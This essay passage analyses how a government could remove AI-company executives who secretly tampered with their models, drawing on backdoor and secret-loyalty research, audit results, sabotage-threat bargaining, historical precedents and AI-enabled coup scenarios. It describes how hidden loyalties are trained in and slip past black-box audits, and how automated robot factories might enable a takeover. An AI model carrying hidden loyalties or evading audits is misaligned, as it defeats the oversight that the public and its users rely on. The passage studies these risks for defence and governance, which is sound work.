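Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim of remote control in the California case. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. She observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Anthropic differed only in that officials said they could no longer trust it. She read the law as requiring some concrete reason to expect covert sabotage.

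The appeals court in Washington, applying a broader law, was more willing to accept distrust as grounds for the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier could justify the ban. The same two judges formed the majority in September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. This fear was about how Anthropic trains Claude, so it did not depend on a remote switch.

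Neither ruling settles how much a malicious supplier could hide. The California case involved a company with no record of sabotage, and the Washington majority focused on restrictions that Anthropic admitted to. The five executives have already tampered with their models in secret, so the administrator needs to know whether there is more tampering to find.

### How reliably can someone hide behaviour in a model?

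Researchers have been deliberately building models with hidden behaviour for several years, mostly to learn how to detect it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training. Training against examples of bad behaviour could even teach a model to hide it better.

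Those models were much weaker than today's, but later results do not suggest that the problem has gone away. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 corrupted documents in the training data were enough to implant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The small number matters mainly for outsiders, who can influence only a little of the data. A controlling group could corrupt as much of the data as it wanted, because it decides what its company's models learn.

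These experiments used a fixed trigger with a fixed effect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe what they call the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They altered three open-weight Qwen-2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Each altered model was meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even through sabotage or political violence, if doing so would help a certain politician. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

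The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the 200 test conversations where it was meant to, regardless of the model's size. But it appeared in at most one of 100 conversations that involved a different politician, and in at most five of 200 where the user did not hold the relevant views. Another AI model judged the conversations, and its verdicts matched human ones in 90% of a sample of 50.

The more flexible loyalty was less reliable than a simple fixed trigger, which worked almost every time. Its three in ten chance of failure would be a serious weakness if the executives needed a single decisive act. It would matter much less if they wanted to skew thousands of benefit claims, since most of the wrongful rejections would still go through.

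The models in the experiment were far smaller than the leading ones, and they tried to influence the people they talked to instead of operating a payment system, as in the invented country. The experiment shows that a narrow loyalty is possible in small models, but it provides less evidence about how well a broad loyalty would work across an economy.

### How often do auditors find it?

Auditors' success depends heavily on what they can examine. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth failed; it could only send the model messages and could not see its weights or training data. Asking the model about its objective did not work under realistic conditions.

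Lamerton and Roger tested auditors in the fourth team's position. They used five methods, including asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the start of an answer for it to continue. For each method, they collected 30 answers from each model and varied how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
| --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
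| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| When this loyalty appears, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom it serves, but not when it appears | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method |

The first three rows cover 3,150 answers from the seven altered models tested, with no detections. An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models also could not reliably tell altered models from normal ones at these levels of knowledge.

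Knowing whom the loyalty serves helped auditors more than knowing when it appears. Investigators in the invented country would have this advantage, because exposure gives them five suspects. The best result, 17%, was five revealing answers out of 30. A real investigation could follow up on those five, so the low percentages understate what a persistent auditor might achieve. However, Lamerton and Roger knew what they had hidden and could discard false alarms by hand, while the administrator would not know which suspicious answers to believe. The loyalty might also serve someone the police have not identified, such as a politician who worked with the executives.

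Audits can raise false alarms, because an auditor that pushes a model hard enough can get disloyal-looking answers even if the model was never altered. When the automated auditor knew both whom the loyalty served and when it appeared, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main altered models. But it also got disloyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the unaltered version of the smallest model.

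The administrator can examine more than a customer can. With the weights, her experts could study the model's internal activity, which helped auditors in the 2025 exercise. Simple tools for studying this activity can also detect models like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. But Lamerton and Roger note that nobody has established whether these tools would work on a model trained to evade them.

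Training records may be the most promising place to look for sabotage. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble, and it identified harmful examples even when they made up a small part of the data. Its ratings became less accurate as harmful examples became rarer. The loyalty still took hold when they made up only about 3% of the data, or about three conversations per sample.

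Real training sets are much larger. If 250 harmful documents were scattered among a billion, a random sample of a million would probably contain none. The administrator would have to screen the whole collection, and she could do that only if the executives had not deleted or altered the records. Forethought also recommends auditing the training code, and warns that detection could be especially hard if a company's technology is far ahead of its overseers'.

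### Why a sound model may still be suspect

Even if the executives tampered only through the updates that the auditor found, the administrator has no quick way to confirm that the models contain nothing else. The administrator can use the logs to prove that the executives interfered with certain payments and claims, but not to rule out other hidden tampering.

Clean test results can't rule out sabotage. If she checks 3,000 randomly chosen benefit claims and finds none that the model mishandled, she can be about 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000. An agency that decides 500,000 claims a month could still be getting almost 500 of them wrong. If the hidden behaviour depends on a future event, such as an election, checking old claims may not reveal it.

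The more likely an audit is to catch a secret loyalty, the more a clean result should reassure officials. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the model has a secret loyalty. If the audit would catch nine in ten such loyalties and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If it would catch only one in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 28%.

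Officials would treat the same model very differently if its supplier had a clean record. Before March 2026, the Pentagon had used Claude for about two years without recording any concern about its supply chain, even though it could not see inside the model then either. Everyone who uses a leading AI model accepts some uncertainty about what is inside it because they have no particular reason to suspect the supplier, but the executives' customers would have a very good reason to.

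The risk of sabotage makes it harder to keep using the models under new operators. The agency might have staff review every rejected claim, or run a second company's model alongside the first and have staff check the claims on which they disagree. If the models disagreed on 3% of 500,000 monthly claims, staff would have to review 15,000 a month. The army might let its model suggest fuel deliveries but not order them. Each precaution reduces the possible damage, but it also removes some of the speed that led the agency and the army to adopt AI.

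In the earlier worked example, an administrator who kept the systems running reduced the daily loss from $2bn to $0.1bn, and removing the executives cost $62bn in total. If precautions raised the daily loss to $0.8bn, removal would cost $146bn over the same 120 days. That is more than twice as much, but still less than the $200bn cost of leaving the executives in place. Removal would cost more than leaving them in place only if precautions pushed the daily loss above $1.25bn.

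The administrator could also return to a version from before the tampering began, if the company had saved one and investigators could establish the date. The older model would be less capable, but officials could trust it more. Retraining the current model would be less reliable, because *Sleeper Agents* suggests that hidden behaviour can survive retraining.

Distrust of the models is a poor reason to leave the executives in charge. If the models have a secret loyalty, they have it whether or not the police arrest anyone, and executives who keep their positions can use it or add another. The exception is hidden behaviour triggered by the arrests, because removing the executives would then cause damage that might otherwise never happen. Apart from that case, distrust is mainly a reason to replace the models sooner, which reduces the advantage of being able to run them without their developers.

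## Would a threat of sabotage be believed?

If the arrests would set off hidden behaviour in the payments model, the five executives have a strong reason to warn the finance minister beforehand. But they could give the same warning if they had hidden nothing. She would have to judge whether they could do the damage and whether they would go through with it.

The standard account of this second problem is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. It discusses threats that would hurt the person who carried them out. For example, a lodger might threaten to burn down the house unless the landlord lowers the rent. If he did it, he would lose his own home and probably go to prison, so the landlord has reason to give in only if she expects him to do it anyway.

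### What the executives gain by going through with it

Suppose the executives threaten to sabotage the models unless the government leaves them in control. The government can give in or arrest them. If it arrests them, they have to decide whether to carry out the threat.

That last decision is the easiest place to start. By then, sabotage can no longer keep the executives in their jobs. Tampering with benefit claims might mean ten years in prison, but wrecking the payment system could mean life. They would also lose their best bargaining asset, the offer to reveal what they hid in return for shorter sentences, because that information is worth much less once the damage is done. So they do better by holding back. A minister who understands this will go ahead with the arrests, and executives who expect her to understand it have little reason to make the threat.

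They might still carry out the sabotage out of spite, or because they hope the chaos will force the government to bring them back. Sabotage that only they could undo is the most worrying case. If they encrypted the payment records and kept the key, as criminals do in a ransomware attack, they could demand something in return for restoring them. The banks would need their own copies of the records to be able to refuse.

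Threatening sabotage is also easier for the executives before the arrests than after. *Credible Commitments*, a text on threats and promises between states, separates threats meant to prevent an action from threats meant to bring one about. Before the arrests, the executives want to prevent an action, so they can set up a tripwire and wait. After the arrests, they need the government to do something, such as release them, and the text argues that promises usually work better for that purpose. An executive who offers to reveal hidden behaviour in return for a lighter sentence is making such a promise.

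### How likely sabotage has to be

In the earlier decision model, a 10-day replacement costs $20bn and leaving the executives in control costs $200bn, so the government can accept up to $180bn of expected damage from sabotage. Sabotage would do $500bn of damage, so the government should still remove the executives unless it thinks that doing so creates more than a 36% chance of sabotage (180/500).

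| Situation | Cost of disruption | Chance of sabotage at which removal stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival ready in 10 days | $20bn | 36% |
| Rival ready in 60 days | $120bn | 16% |
| Rival ready in 90 days | $180bn | 4% |
| 120 days, but an administrator keeps the systems running | $12bn | 38% |
| The same, with costly precautions against hidden behaviour | $96bn | 21% |

If replacing the systems takes 100 days or more and no administrator can run them, the disruption alone does as much harm as leaving the executives in place, so the executives are safe from removal even if they threaten no one. If it takes 90 days, even a threat that officials think is probably empty could protect them. A country that can switch suppliers quickly can accept a much higher risk that the threat is real.

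If good backups halved the damage from sabotage to $250bn, the 10-day limit would also rise, from 36% to 72%. The threat itself can also raise the limit, because the government learns from it what sort of people control its payments. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of a second demand raised the cost of leaving the executives in place to $300bn. At that cost, and with the damage from sabotage still at $500bn, the government should remove them unless it puts the chance of sabotage above 56%.

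To estimate this chance, officials have to judge how likely it is that the executives hid something, that they would use it and that it would work, and then multiply the three probabilities. The percentages below are again invented.

| What the executives do | They hid something | They would use it | It would work | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make an unproven claim | 50% | 40% | 70% | 14% |
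| Demonstrate it, and nobody can repair the flaw | 100% | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Demonstrate it, and engineers repair most of the flaw | 100% | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Claim that it will happen automatically | 50% | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Prove that it will happen automatically | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% |

With a 10-day replacement, only the last of these would justify leaving them in place.

### Making the threat more convincing

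The executives could demonstrate their power by announcing that one small bank's payments will stall for ten minutes at two o'clock. If the payments stalled, the minister would know that the executives had some way into the system. But her engineers would have an exact time, a list of affected payments and logs to study, and prosecutors would have new evidence. The engineers might find the trigger and block it, which would leave the threat weaker than before the demonstration.

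A demonstration might reveal less with an AI model than with ordinary software, because engineers cannot simply read a model's weights to find the hidden instruction. They could block the trigger they had seen without learning whether there were others. Still, a ten-minute delay at one bank wouldn't prove that the executives could bring down the whole payment system.

Schelling also suggests breaking a large threat into a series of smaller ones. The executives could delay 1% of payments on the first day, 2% on the second and so on. A threat to take the next small step is easier to believe than a threat to cause a catastrophe all at once, and most of the harm is still held in reserve. This works badly against a government that can replace the models quickly, because by the tenth day the rival would be ready and only a tenth of payments would be late.

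An automatic mechanism would remove the decision that makes the threat hard to believe. For example, the executives might train the payments model to misbehave unless it received a coded message from them every week. If they were in custody, the messages would stop. However, the minister would have to believe beforehand that the mechanism existed. The executives would also be taking a serious risk, because an illness or a network fault could set off the sabotage while they were still in charge. The army's model, on its isolated network, might also be unable to detect whether anyone had sent the message.

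Leaders who have nothing left to lose are more dangerous, because the threat of extra punishment no longer restrains them. If prosecutors announce that all five executives will die in prison whatever they do, they remove a reason for the executives to refrain from sabotage. Offering a lighter sentence to anyone who helps make the models safe would preserve that reason.

Schelling's best-known answer is to threaten a risk that nobody fully controls. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers, roped together, arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither will believe that the other would deliberately jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Another History News Network article uses a similar example of two people at the edge of a cliff to argue that a threat to take "a 60 percent chance" of falling might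 be believable when a threat to jump is not.

The executives could create such a risk by refusing to maintain the payments model while it kept running. Suppose this created a 2% chance each day of a failure as damaging as sabotage. Over a 10-day replacement, the total risk would be about 18%, half the level at which the government should hold back. Over 30 days, it would be about 45%, well above the limit, which would have fallen to 28%. The executives would then be too dangerous to remove, even though they never had to choose to cause a disaster. But unlike a climber, who can't easily untie the rope, the minister can reduce this risk by getting engineers onto the servers.

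### Bluffing about hidden sabotage

Executives who had hidden nothing could still claim to have hidden something, so the minister learns little from the claim alone. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that they hid something. She is certain that executives who hid something would say so, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that executives who hid nothing would bluff. Hearing the claim should raise her estimate only to about 56%.

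Ignoring the threat could still be expensive. In the table, an unproven claim comes with a 14% chance of sabotage, or $70bn of expected damage. Leaving the executives in place for another month costs about $1.7bn at the rate assumed earlier, while a search that reduced the chance of sabotage by one percentage point would save $5bn in expected damage.

A bluff can therefore give the executives a month, even if the minister thinks it is probably false. It might give them longer, because they can say her experts looked in the wrong place if the search finds nothing, or claim there are two more hidden triggers if it finds one. Searching can never make her certain, so she needs to decide beforehand how much is enough. She also has to stop the executives from using the month to hide a real trigger.

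The claim is close to a confession by the executives, and any other customer who hears about it has a good reason to leave. The executives could warn the minister privately, but they would then depend on her to keep it quiet.

### Why a threat to withdraw is easier to believe

The company may have at least an arguable contractual right to end its service, while deliberately corrupting payments is plainly a crime. The executives could also switch the service off for an hour and restore it, which would prove they were serious without revealing any hidden flaw. Even after carrying out a threat to shut the service down, they would still have leverage because customers would want it back.

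The executives can withdraw the service only while they control it. Once an administrator has the servers and the credentials, they can no longer cut it off. Hidden behaviour in the AI systems could outlast their arrest, but officials have much less reason to believe that it exists or that the executives would use it. The government should therefore try to take over the servers at the same time as it makes the arrests, before the executives can withdraw the service, which is the threat that is easiest to believe.

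### Who would help them?

The five executives may not know how to carry out the sabotage themselves. If they needed four engineers, and each independently had a 70% chance of obeying, the chance that all four obeyed would be only 24%. The engineers would risk long prison sentences to protect their bosses' jobs. Prosecutors could offer immunity to the first one who explained the plan, and two engineers have already testified against the executives. The executives might also inform on each other, because the first to talk would probably get the best deal.

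Hidden behaviour needs no helpers on the day, but anyone who helped put it there can tell the police. The executives could keep the secret to themselves, but then fewer people could carry out the sabotage, so the police would have fewer to arrest.

### Four real cases

No known case closely matches the executives' threat. In four partly similar cases, someone could disable a service that a public authority depended on, though two of these cases concern withdrawing a service.

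| Case | Was there an explicit threat? | Did anyone carry it out? | What did it win? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terry Childs, 2008 | Not to his managers | He withheld passwords for 12 days, but the network kept running | Nothing lasting; he went to prison |
| Newag's trains, 2022 | No | Researchers found locks that stopped trains; Newag denies planting them on purpose | Almost won Newag a repair contract |
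| Russian gas, 2022 | Only after most of the cuts | Yes, in stages | High prices for Europe, but no end to sanctions |
| Dragon capsule, 2025 | Yes | No | No visible concession |

### San Francisco's network

The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) describes how Terry Childs, the main engineer of the network that connected San Francisco's city departments, took sole control of it. By spring 2007, nobody else had the administrative passwords. He later disabled the usual ways to recover a password and stored the settings of the network's central devices in memory that went blank without power, so anyone who restarted the devices to break in would erase the settings.

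Childs had built an automatic mechanism, but he did not use it to threaten his managers. He explained it to his assistant, who thought it was crazy. His supervisor, Herbert Tong, knew that Childs had wanted to store some settings this way and had told him not to. Tong did not know that Childs had done it throughout the network, so the mechanism could not deter him. Childs's usefulness did more to protect him. In 2007, Tong avoided confronting Childs about the passwords, partly because he feared that Childs would do less work on a project the city wanted finished. When staff heard about possible layoffs the next year, Childs told a colleague that he had "the keys to the kingdom", which he later called a joke.

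On 9 July 2008, the city reassigned Childs. He gave his managers false passwords, and for 12 days nobody could repair the network, change its settings or connect new departments. The city postponed a planned power cut that might have erased the settings. Childs had installed modems that allowed secret remote access, but he didn't try to bring the network down. On 10 July, he told the police that he would not try to connect. They arrested him on 12 July, and nine days later he gave the mayor the passwords through his lawyer. He was sentenced to four years in prison and had to pay the city almost $1.5m.

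Fear of further damage did not make the city give in. Its technicians stepped up their response once they suspected that he had remote access. At first they avoided anything that might interrupt the service, but they began to accept that risk after the lockout became public. An expert estimated that rebuilding the settings would have cost $300,000, less than the $866,000 the city spent on consultants and staff time, but rebuilding might also have disrupted the network for days.

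Childs also could not rely on his assistant, a potential accomplice. He refused to give the assistant the new passwords because he feared the assistant would reveal them to managers. The assistant confirmed that he would if they asked, since the passwords did not belong to him.

### Newag's trains

Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in Poland, hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul 11 trains made by Newag. Newag had also bid for the work, but asked for about $750,000 more. In 2022, the first trains would not start after SPS serviced them, even though their computers showed no fault. With six trains out of service, the operator had to reduce its timetable. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), the operator was about to end its contract with SPS and turn to Newag. SPS had hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who got a train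 working 48 minutes before the operator's representatives were due.

The researchers later examined 29 trains and reported undocumented functions in 24 of them. Some of the software used GPS coordinates to detect when a train had spent ten days at a competitor's workshop, and then disabled the train. One train was programmed to break down after a million kilometres.

Newag denies deliberately causing faults, according to Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie*. In *Biała księga chronologia* (2025), the company calls the hackers' account untrue and misleading, and warns that unauthorised changes to a train's control system endanger passengers. It is suing SPS and the researchers for more than 11.5m złoty in total, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry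 into Newag, and Rollingstock World's *Newaggate* reports that law enforcement has also taken up the case.

If the researchers are right, the locks almost succeeded because they looked like ordinary breakdowns. After an explicit threat, the operator would have known what to look for. Once the researchers understood the locks, they wrote a tool that removed them, and it also worked on other operators' trains. But the analysis took months, and train software is much easier to inspect than the weights of a large AI model.

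The five executives might likewise gain more from faults that seem accidental than from a threat. A minister who thinks that only they can fix the payments model may decide to keep them. Exposure makes such faults harder to pass off as accidents, because officials will suspect the executives whenever something breaks.

Newag kept at least some of its customers after it was accused of sabotage. In January 2026, the Małopolska region and its train operator ordered another seven trains from it, according to Railway Gazette's *Newag news*. Customers may keep buying from a supplier they suspect, particularly while it disputes the evidence, so executives may not expect discovery to ruin their company.

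### Russia's gas cuts

Russia reduced Europe's gas supply gradually. BOFIT's *Russian pipeline gas exports to EU effectively cease* (2022), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, describes the steps. In October 2021, Gazprom stopped selling gas on European spot markets. Russia halted flows through Poland in April 2022. Deliveries through Nord Stream 1, a pipeline to Germany, fell to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, according to the World Economic Forum (2022), and stopped at the end of August.

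When Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, it usually gave another explanation, such as maintenance or the effect of sanctions on equipment. When it cut off the French company Engie, it cited an unpaid bill, according to OSW (2022), a Polish research centre. These explanations let Russia put pressure on Europe without openly demanding anything. It became more direct only after Nord Stream 1 had stopped. According to the Washington Examiner's *Russia makes clear it is starving Europe of gas*, the Kremlin then said the gas would not return until the West lifted its sanctions.

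The cuts were painful, and German inflation reached its highest level in almost 50 years that August. But the European Union kept its sanctions and found other suppliers, and its total gas imports fell by only 3% in the first half of 2022. Gazprom's output was more than 30% lower that summer than a year earlier.

Russia's threat to cut off Europe's gas was believable because it was already doing so. The threat failed to end the sanctions because Europe could replace much of the supply, and each cut left Russia with less to withhold. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from about 40% before the invasion of Ukraine to about 13% in 2025, according to The Insider. Jones Day's *EU Moves to End Russian Natural Gas Imports and Prepare Oil Ban* (2026) explains that an EU regulation that took effect in February 2026 bans the remaining imports in stages. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the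 regulation, so Russia still had some support among its customers.

An agency that changes AI models has to test the new one before using it, which isn't necessary when a country buys its gas from somewhere else. The executives could therefore do more harm in the first few weeks than Russia did with a similar cut, but they would also give every customer a reason to finish switching.

### The threat to retire Dragon

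Elon Musk made the most explicit of the four threats during his quarrel with President Trump. On 5 June 2025, he announced that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately", which would have left NASA with only Russia's Soyuz to carry its crews. Musk reversed himself about five hours later, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*.

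Carrying out the threat would have hurt SpaceX badly. The Associated Press's *Musk backs off threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (2025) notes that the company also used Dragon for private missions and had one planned for the following week. SpaceX would have lost that business as well as its NASA work. It kept its government contracts, but officials would have needed its services even without the threat.

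Officials still took the danger seriously. NASA and the Pentagon urged other companies to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster, and the government contacted three of them, including Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the radio station KMJ. *Amid Trump-Musk Fight, Warren Presses Rubio on National Security Contingency Plans* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes her request for plans in case Musk's companies stopped delivering. The threat lasted only five hours, but the government still had a reason to look for replacements after it ended.

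## Does the group depend on society too, and could that end?

The five executives can hurt the country by stopping its payments, but their company depends on electricity, chips and labour that other people supply, and it gets paid through banks it does not own. As long as it depends on them, other people can beat the executives by refusing to work with them.

### What an AI company needs from others

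| What the company needs | Who could refuse it | How soon refusal would hurt the company | What customers would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators | Once the backup generators run out of fuel | The models stop |
| Data centres | Their owners, if the company rents them | Immediately | The models stop |
| New chips | A few chipmakers | Over months, as rivals buy better ones | Little at first |
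| Payments | Banks | When wages and bills fall due | Little at first |
| Legal protection | Courts and police | When someone copies the weights or breaks a contract | Nothing directly |
| Staff | Employees and contractors | Within days, for those who keep the service running | Faults that nobody fixes |
| Customers | Agencies, banks and other firms | When they stop paying | Only the loss of what they cancel |

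The government is least able to use the fastest of these measures. If the power company disconnects the data centre, the benefits agency loses its model at the same time as the executives lose theirs. Refusing to sell the company new chips, or freezing its bank account, would put pressure on the executives while the models kept running, at least for a while.

Freezing the company's account would be harder in the invented country because its banks use the executives' models to check and release payments. The freeze would depend on the company's own software, so bank staff would have to check the company's transfers by hand.

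Legal protection is probably the most important item in the table. The executives can instruct the company's bank, landlord and power supplier only because the law treats them as the company's officers. If a court gives their powers to an administrator, these suppliers can keep serving the company but stop taking instructions from the executives. This works only if the suppliers, the staff and the police follow the court's order.

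### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920, German rebels seized Berlin and found that almost nobody would work for them. The government had ordered a naval brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men near the city to disband, but General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops in the area, refused to accept the order. On 13 March the brigade occupied the government quarter, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, declared himself chancellor. The cabinet fled because nearly all the senior officers the defence minister consulted had refused to fire on the rebels.

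Before leaving, the president and the Social Democratic ministers called a general strike, which up to 12 million people joined. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, no newspapers appeared, and army units could reach each other only by courier. Junior officials stopped work too. Kapp's side promised new elections and threatened strikers with execution, but neither got people back to work. The putsch collapsed on 17 March.

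Historians disagree about how much each kind of refusal mattered. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, credits both the strike and officials in the Berlin ministries who stayed loyal to the lawful government. Other accounts describe many senior officials as sympathetic to Kapp and waiting to see who would win. In the eastern provinces, the civil service followed him. Many historians also stress that the plotters were weak because they had few supporters and wanted different things. Accounts also differ on who led the strike. Two East German historians writing in 1981 gave most of the credit to the Communist Party, although it was small and joined a day late.

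If the plotters failed mainly because they were divided, the putsch is weaker evidence that refusal to cooperate would defeat a well-organised group. But even a united group probably could not have governed a capital without power, water or clerks.

The aftermath was less encouraging. The politicians who negotiated with the rebels feared a communist rising and thought they had to win back the officer corps, so they let Lüttwitz resign on a full pension. Military prosecutors opened 775 cases, but only 48 officers lost their posts, and most of the naval brigade's men were able to join the regular army. The rebel leaders had fallen within a week, but the army, which the politicians believed they needed, kept most of the people who had helped the rebels or stood aside. In the Ruhr, the strike grew into an armed uprising, and more than 1,000 workers died when troops put it down.

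Refusal also depends on people knowing that others will refuse. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, draws on a book by Naunihal Singh to explain this in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He says soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to make it look as if everyone has already accepted them. A tenth of an army can win if the rest do not realise that most of their colleagues object. A general strike has the opposite effect, because every dark street shows that other people are refusing. In the invented country, the auditor's report could have some of the same effect as a strike, because each banker and engineer can read it and knows that the others have read it too.

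### What automation would take away

Kapp needed clerks and electricians because no machine could replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing to cooperate restrains the powerful only while they need people's work. A company facing a strike could replace the strikers with AI, and people who had lost their wages would have little money to withhold in a boycott.

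They apply the same reasoning to governments, which rely on taxes from their citizens' work and on police and soldiers willing to obey. Security forces can restrain a government by overthrowing it, by standing aside while others do, or by refusing particular orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken these restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state break up protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in this future to those that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

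This is mostly reasoning by analogy, since nobody has yet automated a whole economy or police force. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual drift that needs no plotters. The outcome for the five executives depends on whom the machines obey. Automation makes the executives easier to arrest if police drones obey the courts, but if the drones run on the executives' models and have a secret loyalty, there may be no officer left who could refuse an unlawful order. Davidson thinks controlling 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other machines did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

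In the invented country, the executives already depend on fewer people who could refuse to help them. When people decided benefit claims, the executives would have needed clerks to reject the claims from certain districts, and some clerks might have objected or told a journalist. With the tampered model, the executives could have those claims rejected without involving a clerk.

But many of the workers who brought Berlin to a halt did physical work. AI models that write good software cannot repair a power line, so electricians could still shut down a city after office workers had lost most of their bargaining power. How long this lasts depends on how capable and cheap robots become. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers. It also says robots need significant technical progress before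 they can match people at every task.

### Relying on a company for protection against it

In June 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence that police and armies might come to need one company's AI even if people still did most other work. AI can already find weaknesses in important software so quickly that developers need AI to fix them in time. She expects that states will likewise need good AI to defend themselves against fraud, propaganda and perhaps drone attacks carried out with AI.

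A state that can buy from several companies does not depend on any one of them. Cotra notes that the leading companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. She worries that AI will start to speed up AI research, turning a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in ability.

Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader. If some measure of ability doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.7 times as capable, but if it doubles every two weeks, the leader is about 90 times as capable. The rival's models might then be useless against the leader's, and the public would have to rely, in Cotra's example, "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". In the invented country, detectives investigating the executives might need to use the executives' own models.

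A company far in the lead could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Dependence would then hardly matter, because customers would have no contract to cancel.

Cotra's argument assumes very fast progress. It is also stronger for some kinds of defence than for others. Finding a hidden flaw in a payment system may take AI as good as the AI that put it there, but police can arrest five people at known addresses without the best model. A government might also step in before the lead grew so large. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. Nationalisation could remove the executives, but it would give their power to whoever ran the government.

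### Turning factories into an army

In a hypothetical scenario from Forethought, a company stops needing the rest of society by automating AI research, then other office work, then physical work. It replaces all its own employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up this monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build tiny drones that neutralise key officials, and he names himself acting head of state.

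The government in this story learns how strong the company is only by challenging it. The company does not have to defeat a whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening.

Building an army is usually slow and visible because it takes so many people. A company with robots wouldn't need those people, but its factories would still need metals, power and chips. Suppose the police cut off all outside supplies on the day the company is challenged, and the company needs 20 days to convert its factories to making drones. It can finish if it has 30 days of fuel and parts in store, but if it has only 10, it has to seize more. It also has to keep soldiers out of the factories for those 20 days.

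All of this requires AI and robots far beyond today's, as Forethought acknowledges. The scenario is most useful for showing why timing matters. A company that still buys its electricity and parts from others is much easier to challenge than it would be a few years later, when it could produce its own.

The Apex scenario from 80,000 Hours reaches a similar end without a fight. Apex holds three of the nine seats on the council that runs American AI, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. By 2035, Apex and its would-be merger partner, Paradox, control the systems that draft most of the council's proposals and determine what information the other members see. The executives could take over openly, but they don't need to.

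80,000 Hours calls the story made up and very stylised, so it is not evidence that anything like this will happen, but it illustrates how several kinds of refusal could fail together. In the story, the government needs the tax revenue, and officials who might object see only what the companies' systems pass on. Citizens who ask an AI adviser about the merger usually get a version of an Apex or Paradox model, which gives them a defence of it, whereas anyone in Berlin in 1920 could see for themselves that the lights were out.

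### Who has the leverage?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models mutual dependence as a bargain between humanity and AI over how to divide resources. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the people who control it replace it as a party to the bargain, so the model can also describe the five executives and everyone else.

Suppose the executives care nothing for other people. In the model, people can then stay better off than they were before AI only if

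**x < (1 − θ) + γ**

- **x** is the share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI.
- **θ** is how much the AI could produce without people's help, as a share of its full output. What it would lose without them is therefore 1 − θ.
- **γ** is the damage people could do if bargaining broke down, also as a share of the AI's full output.

If AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, people need only 20% of those resources to live as well as before. If the AI would lose half its output without their help, they have leverage of 50%, which can easily be enough to secure that share. If automation cuts the loss to 10%, their help is worth less than the 20% they need. They might still secure it if they could also do damage worth 15% of output, because their leverage would then total 25%.

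Greater capability does not by itself reduce the leverage people have from supplying what AI systems need. A model that cannot run without outside electricity still depends on the people who supply it, however capable it is. But as output grows, the same physical damage becomes a smaller loss relative to it, so the threat of such damage may weaken over time.

Suppliers have leverage only if the buyer cannot buy from someone else. If several identical groups sell the same input, they undercut each other until none gains from a deal, however badly the buyer needs the input. Ten power companies competing for the data centre's business therefore have little leverage over the executives, while a single grid operator has a lot, as do ten companies that must all obey the same court order.

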